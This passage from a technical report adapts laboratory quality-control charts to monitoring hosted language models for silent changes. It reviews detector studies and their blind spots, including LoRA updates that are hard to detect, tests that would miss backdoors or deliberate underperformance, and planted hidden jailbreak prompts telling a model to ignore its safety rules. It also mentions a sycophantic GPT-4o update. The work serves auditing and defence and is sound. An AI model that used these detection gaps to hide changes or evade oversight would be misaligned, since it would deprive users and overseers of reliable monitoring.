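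The simulation was a somewhat unfair test of R_4s because it did not include wider scatter, which the rule is meant to detect. It also used one control per run, but Westgard says to apply R_4s only within a run, which requires at least two. Even when used as intended, the rule adds little. If the scatter doubles and each run has two controls, 1_3s alone would detect the change in 25% of runs and 1_3s with R_4s in 27%, assuming a normal distribution.

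Walker and colleagues also question the usual definition of a false alarm, which counts an alarm as false only if the shift is exactly zero, because many small shifts have no practical importance. During a shift of 1 SD, the full set of rules raises an alarm on 7.7% of measurements, and staff will look for a cause even if the laboratory does not care about shifts of that size. Monitoring a hosted model could create the same problem, because a provider may make many small changes that a user has no reason to investigate.

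### CUSUM and EWMA charts

1_3s looks at each result alone and ignores everything before it. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of deviations, so a small shift that lasts eventually produces a large total. Each result *x*ᵢ first becomes a number of SDs from the mean, *y*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *μ*)/*σ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the baseline mean and SD. The chart then updates two totals, one for upward and one for downward shifts:

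*C*⁺ᵢ = max(0, *C*⁺ᵢ₋₁ + *y*ᵢ − *k*)

*C*⁻ᵢ = max(0, *C*⁻ᵢ₋₁ − *y*ᵢ − *k*)

Both totals start at zero, and the chart gives an alarm when either exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* makes the totals shrink back towards zero when nothing has changed. Users usually set *k* to half the shift they want to detect quickly, so *k* = 0.5 suits a 1-SD shift.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots an average in which older results count for less:

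*z*ᵢ = *λx*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*z*ᵢ₋₁, starting from *z*₀ = *μ*

The weight *λ* lies between 0 and 1. A large *λ* emphasises the latest result and makes the chart behave more like 1_3s, while a small *λ* gives it a longer memory. The limits after *i* results are

*μ* ± *Lσ*√{[*λ*/(2 − *λ*)] × [1 − (1 − *λ*)²ⁱ]}

where *L* sets how wide they are.

A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, applies EWMA and CUSUM charts to 15 artificial results whose mean rises by about 1.3 SDs after the seventh. No result goes beyond 3 SDs, so the 1_3s rule never gives an alarm. An EWMA chart with *λ* = 0.2 gives an alarm at the tenth result. A CUSUM chart with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 reaches 4.98 at the eleventh result, just below its limit, and gives an alarm at the twelfth.

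The chapter also calculates average run lengths with one control per run. The table compares them with approximate values for the full set of Westgard rules, which are 1 divided by the alarm rates that Walker and colleagues found.

| Method | No shift | 1-SD shift | 2-SD shift | 3-SD shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1_3s | 370 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| All five Westgard rules | 160 | 13 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) | 465 | 10 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
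| EWMA (*λ* = 0.2, *L* = 2.938) | 465 | 10 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| EWMA (*λ* = 0.4, *L* = 2.959) | 370 | 13 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

The EWMA chart with *λ* = 0.4 detects shifts of 1 and 2 SDs about as fast as the full Westgard set and gives fewer than half as many false alarms. The Westgard rules are slightly faster for a 3-SD shift. *The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) rule* (Linnet, 2006) reports a similar advantage after setting the false alarm rates equal. With four controls per run and a 1-SD shift, EWMA detected the shift with a probability of 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the multirule procedure.

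Users can also combine a CUSUM chart with a single-result limit to detect both small lasting shifts and large sudden ones. Westgard, Groth and colleagues (1977), in *Combined Shewhart-Cusum Control Chart for Improved Quality Control in Clinical Chemistry*, designed a version that staff could draw by hand. The running total starts only when a result is more than 1 SD from the mean, and the method is out of control if the total passes 2.7 SDs or a single result passes about 3 SDs. They simulated 1,600 runs without error and 400 for each type of error. Compared with the single-result limit alone, adding the CUSUM roughly doubled the chance of detecting a 1-SD shift or drift and slightly increased false alarms. Westgard's group published the multirule procedure four years later.

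Charts that combine past results, such as CUSUM, help only if the fault lasts long enough for them to detect it. A CUSUM chart needs ten runs on average to detect a 1-SD shift. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within a week, so a user who ran one control a day would probably have missed a shift of that size even with CUSUM. Running the controls every few hours would have helped more than using a better chart.

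### The sigma metric

Laboratories choose rules by first deciding how much error they can tolerate. The sigma metric expresses the room for error in SDs:

sigma = (allowable error − bias) / SD

Westgard's example is a cholesterol test with an allowable error of 10%, a bias of 1% and an SD of 2%, which gives a sigma of 4.5. The laboratory then calculates the critical shift, the shift at which 5% of patients' results would exceed the allowable error. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.65 SDs above the mean, so the critical shift is sigma minus 1.65, here 2.85 SDs.

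The 1_3s rule with two controls would detect this shift 69% of the time, based on the arithmetic in the two-control example. This is below the usual 90% target. Westgard recommends four controls, with either the 1_3s/2_2s/R_4s/4_1s rules or a single limit at 2.5 SDs. Both options reach 90% detection with less than 5% false rejections. Westgard prefers simple rules whenever they are good enough.

A more precise test needs simpler quality control. At a sigma of 6, the critical shift is 4.35 SDs, and the 1_3s rule with one control detects it 91% of the time. For a hosted model, the counterpart of sigma is the allowable change divided by the SD of the control score. The bias term drops out if there is no true value to compare the behaviour with.

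Westgard warns that control rules generally perform worse when variation comes from several sources, such as differences within and between runs. A model's score might similarly vary with the time of day because the servers are busier at some hours, and an SD estimated from one hour's results would then be too small.

### Whether multirules are worth their complexity

Schmidt, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Precision quality control*, compared multirules with simple charts over a long series of batches. The mean had a 0.5% to 5% chance of shifting between batches, by any amount up to 6 SDs in either direction, and it could shift again before the first shift was detected. They ran 100,000 trials for each scenario. A missed shift counted as an error only if it exceeded the allowable error.

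For the same risk of missed errors, multirules gave slightly fewer false alarms when the allowable error was below 3 SDs. The advantage disappeared by 4 SDs, probably because only large shifts matter when the allowable error is that big, and 1_3s alone detects most of them. The result depends on assuming that shifts of every size are equally likely, which makes half of them larger than 3 SDs. If most real shifts are smaller, multirules could be useful over a wider range of allowable errors. Schmidt and colleagues say that very little is known about the shifts that laboratory tests undergo, and even less is known about shifts in hosted models.

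*The diagnostic accuracy of quality control rules* compares multirules with a rule based on the mean of two measurements of the same control. For a test with a sigma of 4 and a critical shift of 2.35 SDs, it uses ROC curves, which plot the detection rate against the false rejection rate as the control limit varies. The 1_3s and 2_2s rules together detected the shift 59% of the time. A mean rule with the same false rejection rate would detect it about 72% of the time. In the earlier example of a 2-SD shift, the figures are 41% and 54%. The mean rule has this advantage only when both results shift together. If the controls are two different prompts and a silent change affects only one, averaging them weakens the signal.

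The paper also calculates where on the curve a laboratory should operate. The best point is where the slope equals

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / (*B*/*C*)

Here *p* is the probability that a run contains a critical shift, *B* is the benefit of detecting it and *C* is the cost of a false alarm. With the illustrative values *p* = 0.01 and *B*/*C* = 50, the best mean rule detects 89% of critical shifts and falsely rejects 3.8% of good runs. Even with this rule, about four in five alarms are false because real shifts are rare. A user who has to rerun a large evaluation after every alarm has a higher *C* and should accept a lower detection rate.

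Such rules are hard to test in a working laboratory, as a recent dispute about commercial software shows. Westgard Advisor, a program sold by Bio-Rad, recommends a set of rules for each test. In *Implementation of new Westgard rules suggested by the Westgard Advisor software*, Cristelli, Occhipinti and colleagues (2024) followed its advice for five blood proteins at an Italian hospital for two months. The average variation of the control results was 4.2% at both the start and the end, and the average sigma rose only from 3.75 to 3.77. They concluded that the new rules had not improved the monitoring. Staff also found the 8x, 10x and 12x rules hard to follow, because runs of results on one side of the mean were fairly common.

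Westgard and Bayat (2025), in *Reply to Christelli et al*, objected that control rules cannot make a test more precise, and argued that the study should have asked whether the rules detect more errors. For one of the proteins, they calculated that the recommended rules raised error detection from 15% to 69% and false rejections from 1% to 3%. They disclosed that their company had sold the underlying algorithms to Bio-Rad more than 15 years earlier but receives no revenue from the software.

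The reply is right that variation and sigma describe the test and give little information about the rules. However, its detection figures are calculated, and neither side counted real faults that the new rules caught and the old ones missed. The frequent strings of results could have been false alarms or real small shifts, since the laboratory changed reagent lots during the study.

Counts of alarms from working laboratories have the same limitation. *Applying sigma metrics to assess quality control processes* describes a blood-screening laboratory that recorded 111 out-of-control events in three months under its existing rules and would have recorded 15 under 1_3s with two controls. The paper treats the difference as a reduction in false rejections, but the counts alone don't show whether the other 96 events were false.

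Rules can also fail when applied in a new field. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A modified quality control protocol for infectious disease serology*, report that the Westgard rules were criticised for rejecting too many serology runs. They chose different rules for positive and negative controls, and reset the mean after the first 15 results from each new reagent lot. Users of hosted models will probably need to make similar adjustments.

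Multirules remain popular partly because staff can apply them by eye to a chart they already keep. This convenience matters much less when software does the monitoring. For a hosted model, an EWMA or CUSUM chart with a separate limit for large sudden changes is probably a better starting point than the full Westgard set. Multirules would still be reasonable for someone who keeps a chart by hand and wants a hint about the type of error.

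### Strict checks at start-up, lighter checks afterwards

A laboratory can also use different rules at different times. Faults are more likely when an analyser starts up or after staff change a component, so a two-stage design begins with a strict check designed to have a high chance of detecting them. Once the analyser passes, staff switch to a lighter routine check that raises few false alarms. Westgard proposed a further stage that uses the average of patients' results to decide when the strict check is due again.

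In *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories*, Costa-Pallaruelo, García-Osuna and colleagues (2025) introduced a two-stage design for 35 tests on six analysers at a Barcelona hospital. They required at least 90% detection at start-up and at most 5% false rejections during routine checks. They also set the number of patient samples between checks so that, on average, fewer than one unreliable result would go out before staff found a fault. One of their plans for tests with a sigma between 4 and 5 starts with four controls and the rules 1_3s/2_2s/R_4s/4_1s, then continues with two controls and 1_3s alone.

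They first drew up seven plans but could not automate the switching between them, so they used two general plans and made exceptions for ten tests. Below a sigma of 4, no start-up rule they considered reached 90% detection, and the only remedy was to improve the test. Sodium had a sigma below 4 on all three analysers that measured it. The study shows that a busy laboratory can run such a system, but it did not measure whether the system caught more faults.

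Starting both of a CUSUM chart's totals at half the alarm limit instead of zero also makes the chart stricter at start-up. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this reduces the average time to detect a 1-SD shift that is already present from 10.4 runs to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 runs to 430.

A user of a hosted model could run a strict check after an announced update, or after an alarm has led to a new baseline. A silent change gives no such cue, so the routine check has to detect it, and if that check is too light to do so, the strict check may never run.

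## Experiments that plant a known change in a model

Simulations of control rules use artificial numbers, so their results hold only if real control results fluctuate in the same way. Laboratories can test a method more directly by spiking a sample, or adding a known amount of a substance and checking whether the analyser detects it. Researchers can do the same with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, by altering a copy in a known way and sending the same prompts to the original and the copy. An alarm is a true detection if it occurs on the altered copy and a false alarm if it occurs when they compare the original with itself.

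Outsiders can't count a detector's false alarms or missed changes on a hosted model, because only the provider knows when the model changed. A month without alarms could mean that the model was stable or that the detector missed every change.

Most of the detectors tested on planted changes are identity tests rather than tests of a particular behaviour. Much of the earlier work tried to identify which model from a list of candidates an endpoint is serving. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) separates that problem from drift within a single named model, where the provider considers that it has served the same model throughout. A tool built for the first problem can be useless for the second. For example, LLMmap tells 42 model versions apart with eight prompts, but its designers deliberately chose prompts whose responses small changes to a model would not affect.

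### Comparing whole responses

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test whether two sets of responses to the same prompts could have come from the same distribution. One set comes from the endpoint under test. The other comes from a reference, which can be a local copy of the model or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

Counting exact matches is of little use, because two long responses to one prompt hardly ever match, even if the model is unchanged. The test therefore uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that needs only a similarity score for each pair of responses. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two responses have the same token. The distance is then

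MMD = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

where *A* is the average similarity between two reference responses, *B* is the average between two responses from the endpoint, and *C* is the average between one of each. If nothing has changed, all three are equal and the distance is zero. Suppose a prompt has the one-word answers "red" and "blue", and the share of "red" falls from 80% to 60%. Two reference answers match 68% of the time, two new answers 52% and one of each 56%, so the MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 1.12 = 0.08. To learn how large a distance could arise by chance, Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew both sets from the reference.

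The experiments used altered versions of five models from the Mistral and Llama families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. The prompts were 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, which each model continued for up to 50 tokens. Some altered versions stored the weights at 4, 8 or 16 bits instead of the original 32. Others added a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets software recognise the text later. With ten responses per prompt and a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power, or error detection probability, of 77.4%. Its power was much lower for distinguishing 16-bit weights from the 32-bit originals.

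The test also detected fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. It detected the change in a Llama model more than half the time after one pass of training on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia extracts. Training on one subject evidently changes a model's responses on others, so an identity test can work with prompts unrelated to what the provider changed.

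Gao and colleagues then surveyed 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. Eleven did. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every one. (The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.) One Perplexity endpoint was about as far from Meta's weights as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most audits cost a few cents, and all cost less than a dollar.

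The survey is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted changes, because nobody outside the providers knows what the flagged endpoints were running. It does show that endpoints with the same model name can behave noticeably differently.

### One token and its log probabilities

Detecting a small change in a model takes far more data from sampled text than from log probabilities. If a change raises one token's probability from 50% to 51%, a user who sees only the sampled tokens would need roughly 20,000 samples from before the change and 20,000 from after it for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the endpoint returns log probabilities, the change appears as a rise of 0.02 in the token's log probability, and a few replies may be enough to detect it.

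Chauvin and colleagues built their detector on this. The user sends the letter "x" ten times and asks for one token of output. Each reply includes the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually the top 5 to 20. The user averages each token's value over the ten replies and repeats the procedure later. With *n* tokens and averages *a*ᵢ before and *b*ᵢ after, the test statistic is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

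If a token drops out of one reply's list, it receives the lowest value in that list, since its true value can't be higher.

A permutation test then checks whether *S* is larger than chance would readily explain. Software repeatedly deals the 20 replies at random into two groups of ten and recalculates *S*. If nothing has changed, the real split into "before" and "after" should give an *S* typical of the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an *S* at least as large as the real one, so if 3 in 1,000 do, the p-value is 0.003. The test assumes that replies from the same session are no more alike than replies from different sessions. Collecting one group at a busy hour and the other at a quiet one could break that assumption even if the model has not changed.

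The choice of prompt hardly mattered. Among 16 prompts, the longest did only about one percentage point better than the letter "x". Checking only the first token could miss a change that shortens answers by making the token that ends a response more likely. Providers can also block requests for a single token, deliberately or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

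### The TinyChange benchmark

To compare detectors on equal terms, Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, a benchmark of small planted changes. It takes a model and produces 58 altered versions by four methods:

- ordinary fine-tuning, for between 1 and 512 steps with one example each
- LoRA fine-tuning, a cheaper kind that trains a small set of added weights
- pruning, which sets a fraction of the weights to zero
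- random noise added to every weight

The size of the change doubles from one level to the next. The training examples came from real conversations with GPT-4, so that the altered models would differ only subtly from the originals. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They compared each original with itself 1,000 times, and each altered version with its original 1,000 times. They also mixed the test prompts with other users' prompts in the same batch to reproduce the noise of a busy server.

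They compared log probability tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a quiz of 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra. They scored each detector by its AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen comparison with an altered model gives a higher reading than a randomly chosen comparison of a model with itself. A detector that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

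| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The costs are based on hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices. They work out to one response per prompt per hour, so a test that needs ten new responses per prompt takes ten hours. This does not change the ratio between the methods.

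The confidence intervals for log probability tracking and the quiz overlap a good deal, so the overall scores support a difference in accuracy less firmly than the huge difference in cost. The methods differ more clearly on pruning. Log probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with only one weight in 1,024 removed, whereas the quiz needed one in 16 removed to reach that score and Model Equality Testing needed half. Model Equality Testing's poor overall score is consistent with its 77.4% power against quantisation and watermarks, because many of the changes in TinyChange are far smaller.

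The inventors of log probability tracking also designed the TinyChange benchmark, and they planted only changes to the weights. The benchmark contains no altered system prompts or faulty serving software, which caused most of the incidents of 2025 and 2026. An AUC also averages over every possible alarm limit, including limits that nobody would use. Hourly checks of an endpoint add up to 8,760 a year, so even a 1% false alarm rate would mean about 88 false alarms.

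### Why LoRA is the hardest to detect

All three methods struggled with LoRA fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, whereas LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. In TinyChange, each product had a rank of 8, so it could change its weight matrix in only eight independent directions, and LoRA was applied only to the attention layers.

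This constraint keeps the total change small. Any full update can be broken down into independent directions with sizes *σ*₁ ≥ *σ*₂ ≥ …, and its overall size is the square root of the sum of all the *σ*ᵢ². The best imitation of it that uses *k* directions keeps only the *k* largest terms:

size = √(*σ*₁² + … + *σ*ₖ²)

This can't exceed the size of the full update. Chauvin and colleagues measured the difference on the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B.

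| Training steps | Change with LoRA | Change with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 |

By this measure, 256 steps of LoRA moved the model about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

A provider that retrains a model with LoRA can't assume the change will go unnoticed, because an update large enough to change how the model behaves may be much easier to detect than the ones in TinyChange. TinyChange used a very low learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, used a rate 100 times higher and a rank of 64 to train two models on sets of 500 examples, some harmless and others harmful. Their test detected the change within the first pass through the examples.

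### Prompts on the border between two answers

Most endpoints return no log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes black-box border input tracking (B3IT), a method for these endpoints. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. These prompts give the noisiest record on an unchanged model, and B3IT uses this instability to detect changes.

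Temperature affects how much a small change in scores shifts the choice between tied tokens. Suppose two tokens are tied, and a small change to the model raises the score of one by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.2%, which nobody would notice. Lower temperatures magnify differences between scores, so the same 0.01 has a larger effect.

The paper expresses this as a signal-to-noise ratio. For two leading tokens, the squared ratio per unit of change in the gap between their scores is

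*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*²

where *p* is the probability of one of them and *T* is the temperature. When the tokens are tied, *p* is 0.5 and the numerator stays at 0.25, so the ratio grows without limit as *T* falls. When one token leads clearly, *p* approaches 1 so fast that the numerator shrinks much more quickly than *T*², and the signal vanishes.

| Temperature | Share of the favoured token after a change of 0.01 | Signal, tied tokens | Signal, one token ahead by 1 |
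|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 25 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 2,500 | practically 0 |

At a temperature of 1, tied and ordinary prompts are nearly equally informative. Near zero, almost any change in the model alters the response to a tied prompt, while almost none alters the response to an ordinary one.

Exact ties should be very rare, but rounding and noise on busy servers produce many near-ties that behave like them. To find them, the user sends short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any prompt that gives more than one answer. On nine open-weight models, 20,000 prompts yielded between 105 and 1,182 border inputs. A border input for one model was hardly more likely than chance to be one for a different model, but it often worked at another provider serving the same model.

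The user then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline, and later collects three new answers to each. In the simplest version of the test, any token that appears in one set but not the other counts as a change. Three new answers are too few for this rule, because when two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same answer all three times 25% of the time. The experiments instead measured the size of the change in each token's share of the answers, averaged over the five inputs.

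On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, rerun at temperature zero to make the comparison fairer, scored 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning, which is close to what log probability tracking achieves with much richer data. But B3IT depends on low temperatures, so it would lose most of its advantage on a model with a fixed temperature, such as GPT-6 Astra. It also fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the user then never sees the first token.

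### Ordinary questions and hidden system prompts

Zhu and colleagues used questions that real people had asked ChatGPT and sent each to the endpoint only once, so that providers would not recognise the test. But the auditor needs a trusted local copy of the model, so the method cannot be used on closed models such as Claude and GPT.

For each of 100 prompts, the auditor collects one response from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy, then uses the local copy to score them all. At each position, the local copy lists the possible next tokens from most to least probable, and a response's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' places in those lists. A response that always uses the most probable token scores zero, and less probable tokens raise the score. The endpoint's response gets a rank *r*, the share of local responses that score below it, with ties broken at random.

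If the two models are the same, the endpoint's response is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones, so the 100 ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

Here *n* is the number of prompts and *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*th smallest rank. *ω*² is large if the ranks bunch together, for example because the endpoint's responses are consistently more surprising.

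Zhu and colleagues also considered a provider that sends only some requests to the altered model. They measured power as this share rose from 0 to 100% and averaged it over that range. A test with a 5% false alarm rate and no ability to detect changes would average about 0.05.

| Planted change | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
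| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt, Gemma or Mistral | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit versions. Gao and colleagues had detected 8-bit weights in their own experiments, but they used 250 responses of up to 50 tokens, rather than 100 of up to 30, and a higher temperature. Detection rates depend heavily on such settings, so the rates reported in a paper may not hold for a different panel of prompts.

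The hidden prompts were the only planted change here that resembles the Grok incidents. Each prompt, adapted from jailbreaks found online, was a standing instruction to ignore the model's safety rules. Both tests detected them easily, but these prompts drastically rewrote the model's role. The experiment does not show whether the tests would detect a change as mild as Anthropic's 100-word limit for Claude Code.

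### Auditing a reseller with five small choices

Many people reach models through relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. A relay can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tests for this with five prompts that each ask the model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. When asked to choose at random, models pick some options more often than others, and the options they favour differ from model to model.

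The auditor first collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from a trusted source, usually the developer's own API. An audit of the relay then takes 50 answers per prompt, 250 in all. For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts and gives a p-value *p*ⱼ. The test combines the five values by averaging

tan[π(0.5 − *p*ⱼ)]

and converting the average *t* back into a single p-value, 0.5 − arctan(*t*)/π. This formula lets one strong result count even if the other prompts reveal nothing. If four prompts give p-values of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined value is 0.005.

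Miao and colleagues substituted 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, for one another, which gave 240 pairs of claimed and actual model. They repeated each audit 1,000 times. The average p-value was between 0.001 and 0.0001 for most pairs and about 0.005 for the hardest pair. For the four models they priced, one audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. However, 15 of every 16 comparisons involved a substitute, so this accuracy is weak evidence about false alarms.

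The stored answers can also show which model was substituted. In simulations using the recorded answers, ten responses per prompt were enough to identify the right model 99.9% of the time, provided it was among the candidates. If the relay sent only part of its traffic to the substitute, the test could estimate the share, with a typical error below two percentage points at 500 responses per prompt. That would be accurate enough to measure a substitute that handled 16% of requests, the peak share in Anthropic's misrouting incident, but perhaps not one that handled 0.8%, the share when the incident began.

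Miao and colleagues' most useful result for monitoring silent changes came from audits in which the relay served the right model and only the settings around it changed. They tested four models with 26 such alterations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of its audits after the mildest alterations, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, but some of these led to frequent rejections for the other three models. DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of its audits after moderate alterations, such as an instruction to answer in lower case. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after the larger alterations, such as adding long but neutral context.

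Whether these are false alarms depends on the purpose of the audit. Someone who accused a relay of swapping models on this evidence would be wrong. But an added system prompt is a silent change, so the alarm is correct for a user who wants to know about any such change.

### What an identity alarm leaves open

An identity test can flag a harmless change as easily as a damaging one. Chauvin and colleagues defend this by arguing that any systematic change in outputs can affect reproducibility, so providers should disclose it. That argument is reasonable for a researcher who needs to repeat an experiment exactly, but a company that wants to know whether its medical assistant is still safe could spend a day investigating an alarm caused by a harmless switch to new chips.

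The experiments give only a rough idea of how often a change of hardware would cause a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues ran three unchanged models on two types of Nvidia processor, the A100 and the A6000. Their test wrongly reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and Model Equality Testing did so in 8% to 14%, both above the intended 5%. Neither test is especially sensitive. In TinyChange, all the comparisons of a model with itself ran on one type of chip, the H100, so they don't show how often log probability tracking would raise a false alarm when a provider moves a model to new hardware. Log probability tracking can detect a single training step, so it might well react to such a move.

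Trivial formatting differences can also cause alarms. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, Model Equality Testing rejected it in 100% of trials. The service was omitting the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

A correct alarm doesn't identify which behaviour has changed. Gao and colleagues tested whether their distance measure predicted a change in quality, using programming problems that software could mark. Differences in distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart but equally accurate, often because both got nearly everything wrong in different ways. A method that observes only the first token after "x" has an even weaker link to any particular behaviour. It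 might raise the same alarm for the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic as for one training step on ordinary chat data.

### Betting on a change in one behaviour

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for changes in a particular behaviour instead. A scoring function gives each response a number between 0 and 1, for toxicity, for example. The test compares the distribution of the current model's scores with that of a baseline model, and the user sets how large a difference to tolerate.

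The test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, prompt by prompt, that the two models' scores differ. A small neural network *φ* chooses the bets and learns only from earlier prompts, so it can't adjust a bet after seeing the result. If the baseline response scores *b* and the current response scores *b*′, the wealth is multiplied by

[1 + *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b*′)] / exp(*ε*)

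where *ε* is the tolerance. If the models differ by no more than *ε*, no betting strategy can expect to make money. The test gives an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/*α*, which is 20 for a false alarm rate *α* of 5%. If each prompt raised the wealth by 5%, this would take 62 prompts.

Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%, however long the test runs and however often the user looks at the result. Control charts, by contrast, will eventually give a false alarm even on a stable system. In long-term use, though, dividing by exp(*ε*) gradually reduces the wealth whenever the network has nothing to bet on. At a tolerance of 0.0038, a thousand uneventful prompts would reduce it to about 2% of its starting value, and a real change would then take longer to detect. The user could restart the test from time to time, but each restart carries its own 5%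 risk of a false alarm.

The tolerance corresponds to the allowable change. Richter and colleagues express it as a "neural net distance", the largest average difference in *φ* that the network could produce between the two sets of scores. For a yes-or-no behaviour such as refusal, this distance is slightly less than the change in the refusal rate, if the network can use nearly its full permitted range. A tolerance of 0.05 would then allow the refusal rate to rise or fall by about five percentage points.

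Richter and colleagues planted changes in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B by removing their safety training through fine-tuning, and saved ten versions of each model during fine-tuning. They used prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and scored the responses with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of the mildest changes to Llama. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% when they compared each original model with itself.

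The researchers then trained Llama on five groups of tasks that had nothing to do with removing its safety training, and its toxicity rose in every case. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and rewrite sentences, was more toxic than a public version of Llama deliberately trained to refuse less. The stated purpose of an update is therefore a poor guide to its side effects.

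To choose a tolerance, they measured how far the scores moved when they changed only the sampling settings, and got 0.0038. With that tolerance, the test detected all five versions every time. As they raised the tolerance towards a version's true distance from the original, the test detected that version less often, as it should. For one version, 3 of 24 tests still gave an alarm when the tolerance was above the estimated distance. That is more than 5%, but with so few tests it could be chance.

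A second experiment based the tolerance on the difference that better prompting made to Llama's translations. The test then compared Llama with Aya 23, a stronger multilingual model, and detected the difference in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

Such a test needs a baseline response for every prompt, but the old version of a hosted model may be gone by the time anyone suspects a change. A user would have to save enough baseline responses in advance, and the number saved would limit how long the test could run before prompts had to be reused.

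The test also detects only what its scoring function measures, on the prompts that the user supplies. Richter and colleagues note that it would probably miss a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. An identity test is more likely to detect one, because the training that inserts a backdoor usually changes other responses slightly. The betting procedure also needs a dependable score for each response, and nobody yet has a way to produce one for deception or deliberate underperformance on tests.

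## Choosing control prompts

A behaviour test can detect a change only if the change affects the prompts in the panel. Laboratories face the same limit with control material, so they choose it carefully. Gruber and colleagues recommend using two concentrations, one of them near a medical decision point, and setting the target value from the laboratory's own measurements. They also recommend getting enough stable, uniform material to last a year or more, because every new lot needs a new mean. They prefer material from a company that does not make the test, because a control that closely resembles the calibrator, the material that sets the analyser's scale, can hide the calibrator's errors.

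When a control lot runs low, staff measure the old and new lots side by side. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* (Giannoli, Albarede and colleagues, 2021) suggests doing this for two days for blood-count controls and ten days for a lot that will be in use for a long time. During the overlap, staff still use the old lot to decide whether patients' results can be released.

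Commutability is the hardest requirement to meet. Suppliers often pool, spike, stabilise or freeze-dry blood to get enough of it at useful concentrations. *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* explains that such processing can alter the substance being measured or interfere with its measurement, so the control may no longer behave like a patient's sample.

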